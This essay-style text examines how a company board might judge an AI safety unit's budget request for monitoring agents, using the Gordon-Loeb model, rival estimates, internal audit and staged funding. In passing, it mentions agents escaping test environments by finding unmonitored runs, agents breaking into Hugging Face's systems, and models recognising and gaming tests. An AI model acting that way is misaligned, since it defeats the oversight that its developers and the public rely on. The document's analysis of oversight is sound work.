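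Past incidents help only a little in testing a request. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI probably used between $4 million and $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That range leaves out the paused training, the staff's time and any harm to Hugging Face. Counting only the compute, $2 billion of monitoring would have to prevent at least 133 such break-ins a year to cover its cost. A unit can reach very different totals depending on which losses it counts.

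The board should also ask for separate figures for each kind of incident. Suppose an ordinary break-in has a 50 percent chance of happening each year and costs $500 million, while a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance and costs $100 billion. Monitoring that halves both risks is worth $625 million a year, $125 million from break-ins and $500 million from catastrophes, which is far less than $2 billion. A unit that grouped both as "serious incidents" could by mistake combine the break-in's probability with the catastrophe's cost and value the monitoring at $25 billion a year.

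A budget-holder can also ask how much monitoring reduces the risk. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI replayed the July break-in with its new monitors and found that they would have raised the alarm long before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, but nobody outside the company has published a check of this finding.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

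Break-even analysis shows only whether funding the whole request is better than funding none of it. To work out how much of the request the company needs, a board has to know what the last dollar achieves. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) contains the best-known model of this, applied to how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information.

In their model, L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The probability that an attempt succeeds is v without new spending, and S(z, v) after the firm spends z. The firm's expected net benefit is

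(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

This is largest when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is also the definition of need.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of spending makes the firm perfectly safe. They also assume that the firm can't change how often people attack it and that it is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million. Gordon and Loeb tried two families of formulas for S. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL, and was usually well below it.

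Suppose the developer's chance of a $20 billion incident is 30 percent a year without monitoring. Its expected loss is $6 billion. The limit is 37 percent of that, or $2.2 billion, so the request is within it. Suppose spending z billion dollars lowers the chance to 30/(1 + z) percent. This formula belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions.

| Yearly spending | Chance of an incident | Expected loss | Gain after paying for monitoring |
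|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | $6 billion | $0 |
| $1 billion | 15% | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| $1.45 billion | 12% | $2.45 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $2 billion | 10% | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The full request would prevent expected losses of twice its cost and stays under the limit, but it is about $550 million more than the developer needs. The first $1 billion prevents $3 billion of expected loss, while the second prevents only $1 billion. A board can't discover the excess from a single figure, so it should ask the unit what it would do with half the money and what it would leave out.

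Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always worth the most protection, because protecting it may be too expensive. Similarly, if a model can get round almost any monitor, more monitoring may achieve little, and the developer might do better not to run the model.

### Where the 37 percent limit fails

The limit isn't general enough to support a spending rule for AI agents, but people already use it for one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to spend no more than about a third of expected harm on controlling their agents, and calls anything above that "over-insuring". Its more useful argument is that an organisation must be able to reconstruct what its agents did to know what its controls are worth.

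The Gordon-Loeb rule, that an organization should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss on security, depends on how protection improves with spending. Later mathematicians extended it to many other formulas for that relationship, but *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, acknowledges that it doesn't always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all the original assumptions but where the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100 percent.

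High spending makes sense when it can remove a threat almost completely and each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by nearly as much as the last. Suppose 100 flaws each add $60 million to a developer's expected loss and each cost $50 million to fix. The developer should fix them all, which would cost $5 billion, or 83 percent of the $6 billion expected loss.

Attackers can also respond to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender may sensibly spend up to the full potential loss. AI agents trying to escape a test environment might behave like such an attacker. If they can find the tenth of runs that nobody monitors, monitoring the other nine-tenths may prevent far fewer than nine-tenths of escapes. The original model also assumes a constant threat.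 *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops that assumption.

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets from their model because risk-neutrality is unrealistic when a loss could be ruinous. Most sponsors would pay more than the expected loss of $1 billion to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion.

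The limit is most misleading when the harm falls on other people. Suppose outsiders bear $18 billion of the $20 billion loss. The developer's own expected loss is then $600 million. With the formula in the table, its first dollar of monitoring saves it 60 cents, so its most profitable choice is to buy none. The public still needs $1.45 billion of monitoring. A later version of the model adds outsiders' losses to the firm's own, but a firm will use that version only if somebody makes it pay for those losses. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to estimate how far the law makes firms pay.

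A ministry should count everyone's losses, which can justify spending very large sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI poses that risk over the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. Most scenarios in his model justify at least 1 percent. In the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 30,000 times what Congress gives the government's own testing centre. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His estimate is a good reason to look hard for useful safety work, but it can't justify a particular request, because it doesn't show that the requested work would lower the risk.

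### Who chooses the safety measures

Gordon and Loeb's result also requires someone to find the best measures for whatever sum the firm spends, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when this condition is likely to fail in AI companies.

The essay describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can find methods that sacrifice less usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to give up more, which the essay calls increasing its safety budget. A larger budget is clearly useful if the developer cares about the same risks but is rushed by a competitor. It also works if informed employees can bargain with the developer, for instance by threatening to resign, and then choose the safety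 measures themselves. They will pick those that reduce the most risk for the usefulness lost, and they can see whether the company carries them out.

But a company may be responding to regulators, the public or employees who know little about the subject, in which case it will choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply. Suppose $100 million can buy either better isolation of test environments, which prevents $400 million of expected harm, or a much-publicised training course, which prevents $10 million. If critics prefer the course, doubling the safety budget may just buy two courses. The essay recommends pressing for particular measures, taking into account how easy they are to explain and verify.

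This is a good reason for a board to ask who will spend the money before asking how much they need, but it doesn't tell the board whom to trust. The essay defines safety by the judgement of the person using its model, and openly ignores disagreements among people who worry about AI. A board that needs advice probably can't tell which of them judge the risks well. It can at least look at their record on work that others have checked, such as whether the flaws they reported were real.

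The essay also predicts that companies will run a risk of AI takeover of around 10 or 20 percent a year while producing assessments that put the danger below whatever threshold a regulator sets. That is only its author's expectation, but a company can understate a risk to avoid spending money, just as a safety unit can overstate one to get funding.

### A second estimate

The simplest check on the unit's numbers is to have a rival team estimate them separately. Each team should write down its estimates of the loss, the probability and the effect of the monitoring before seeing the other's. A rival team of five people at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, about a thousandth of the request.

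A second estimate can guard against over-funding or under-funding, depending on who makes it. A team that works for the head of product will probably find exaggerations in the request but miss dangers that the safety unit left out. A second safety team may find those dangers but miss the exaggerations, especially if it and the unit learned about the danger from the same few people.

The board should find out why the teams' estimates differ rather than just average them. If one team puts the loss at $2 billion and the other at $200 billion, the average is $101 billion, which depends almost entirely on the larger figure. The estimates may differ because one team counted only lawsuits and lost customers, while the other counted deaths.

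Some evidence suggests that rival estimates help, but none of it comes from budget requests in AI companies. Repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution trial exposed false readings, and METR's review exposed a misleading statement by Anthropic. In both cases the second team could look at the underlying evidence, whereas a rival team with only the unit's written request could check little more than the arithmetic.

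### Internal audit

Internal auditors could look at that evidence without taking it outside the company. They check whether an organisation's controls work and report directly to its board. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how AI developers could use them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages the most serious risks adequately.

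For the monitoring request, auditors could check whether the system records what the agents do and whether alarms reach somebody who can stop a run. This protects against over-funding if they find that the unit is paying for monitors that don't work, and against under-funding if they find dangerous activity that nobody is monitoring. At OpenAI, an auditor could have taken the staff's reported warnings about monitoring to the board without the executives' permission.

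Auditors have to test the controls themselves, not just the paperwork. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and plans for handling incidents but failed to fix known flaws that hackers exploited in 2017. Checking governance documents is cheap and disturbs few people, but testing a model's abilities needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and the results soon go out of date.

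Audits are also hard to time. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a developer could release three models between audits. A quick review of one problem takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty. More frequent audits take safety staff and engineers away from their work and can exhaust them with requests for documents and interviews.

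Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed. An auditor hired from the safety team would understand the work but might have to check controls they had designed, so the company should make them wait before auditing those controls. Gomez and colleagues don't measure whether internal audit has made any AI developer safer, and there is little sign that developers' existing checks cover the whole organisation. Auditors can tell the board whether it is getting the safety system it paid for, but not whether the danger justifies a system that works.

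### Money in stages

If nobody knows whether the monitoring will work, the board can release the money in stages. Suppose the board sees a 50 percent chance that the system will work as the unit claims, preventing $4 billion of expected loss a year, and a 50 percent chance that it will do nothing. Full monitoring costs $500 million every three months. A pilot on a few runs costs $200 million, takes three months and provides almost no protection, but shows whether the system works.

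| Plan for the first year | Gain if it works | Gain if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the whole year | $2 billion | −$2 billion | $0 |
| Run the pilot, then decide | $1.3 billion | −$0.2 billion | $0.55 billion |
| Monitor everything, then decide after three months | $2 billion | −$0.5 billion | $0.75 billion |

Both staged plans are better than committing the whole sum. But starting with a pilot is worse than starting with full funding and being ready to stop, because the pilot leaves the developer exposed for three months. The pilot is better only if the board thinks the chance of success is below 30 percent.

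Releasing money in stages mainly guards against over-funding. It can lead to under-funding if good engineers leave because they don't know whether their project will still be funded in the spring, or if the board stops funding the work after a quarter with no alarming findings. The board should decide in advance which findings will release more money. For instance, it could require the monitors to catch at least 80 of 100 mock escapes set up by another team. It shouldn't make the money depend on finding something alarming, because that would reward the unit for raising alarms.

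Even a well-designed test may not show how a system will perform in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls its tests proxies, because nobody can test a model in every possible situation and models may recognise that they are being tested. The company found that models prone to gaming tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so test results can be informative even when the exact scores are wrong.

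OpenAI already develops its models in stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted its delayed large training run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. A board would be withholding safety money rather than models, which is closer to what Congress did when it withheld money from TSA over its behaviour-detection programme. That programme still ran for several more years.

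### End dates and protected budgets

An end date would have forced somebody to defend the TSA programme sooner. If a procedure expires on a set date unless somebody renews it, the burden of proof shifts from its critics to its supporters, who have to show that it is useful.

End dates guard against over-funding only if reviewers are willing to refuse renewals. The company that each year added ten rules and removed 5 percent of its existing ones ended up with 200. If it instead gave every rule a five-year life and renewed half of those that expired, the average rule would last ten years and the company would have 100. If it renewed three-quarters, it would be back to 200 and would also have to review 40 rules a year. The research on safety clutter doesn't show that end dates would solve the problem, and a rule that prevents a rare accident can lapse. For the most dangerous activities, the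 old rule should stay in force until the review is finished.

A protected minimum budget guards against the opposite error, giving a safety unit too little. What happened to the ethics teams at Microsoft and Twitter, and to OpenAI's Superalignment team, shows why a unit might need this protection. But none of these teams seems to have had a formal minimum, so their cases don't show that one would have protected them.

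A minimum would have to be much more precise than OpenAI's pledge. A board could reserve 5 percent of all the compute the company uses each quarter for safety work, define which work counts, have internal auditors measure the share, and require a published vote to lower the minimum. Founders who control a company could still win that vote, but the cut would be public.

The cost depends on whether the unit has enough good ideas. For the developer in the example, 5 percent is $500 million a year. If the unit can use only $300 million of that well, the other $200 million is wasted, and executives may also start to see no reason to give safety more than the minimum. The company can avoid much of the waste by lending unused compute to other teams and letting the safety unit claim the same amount later. If the unit instead lost whatever it didn't use, it would have a reason to run pointless experiments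 at the end of every quarter.
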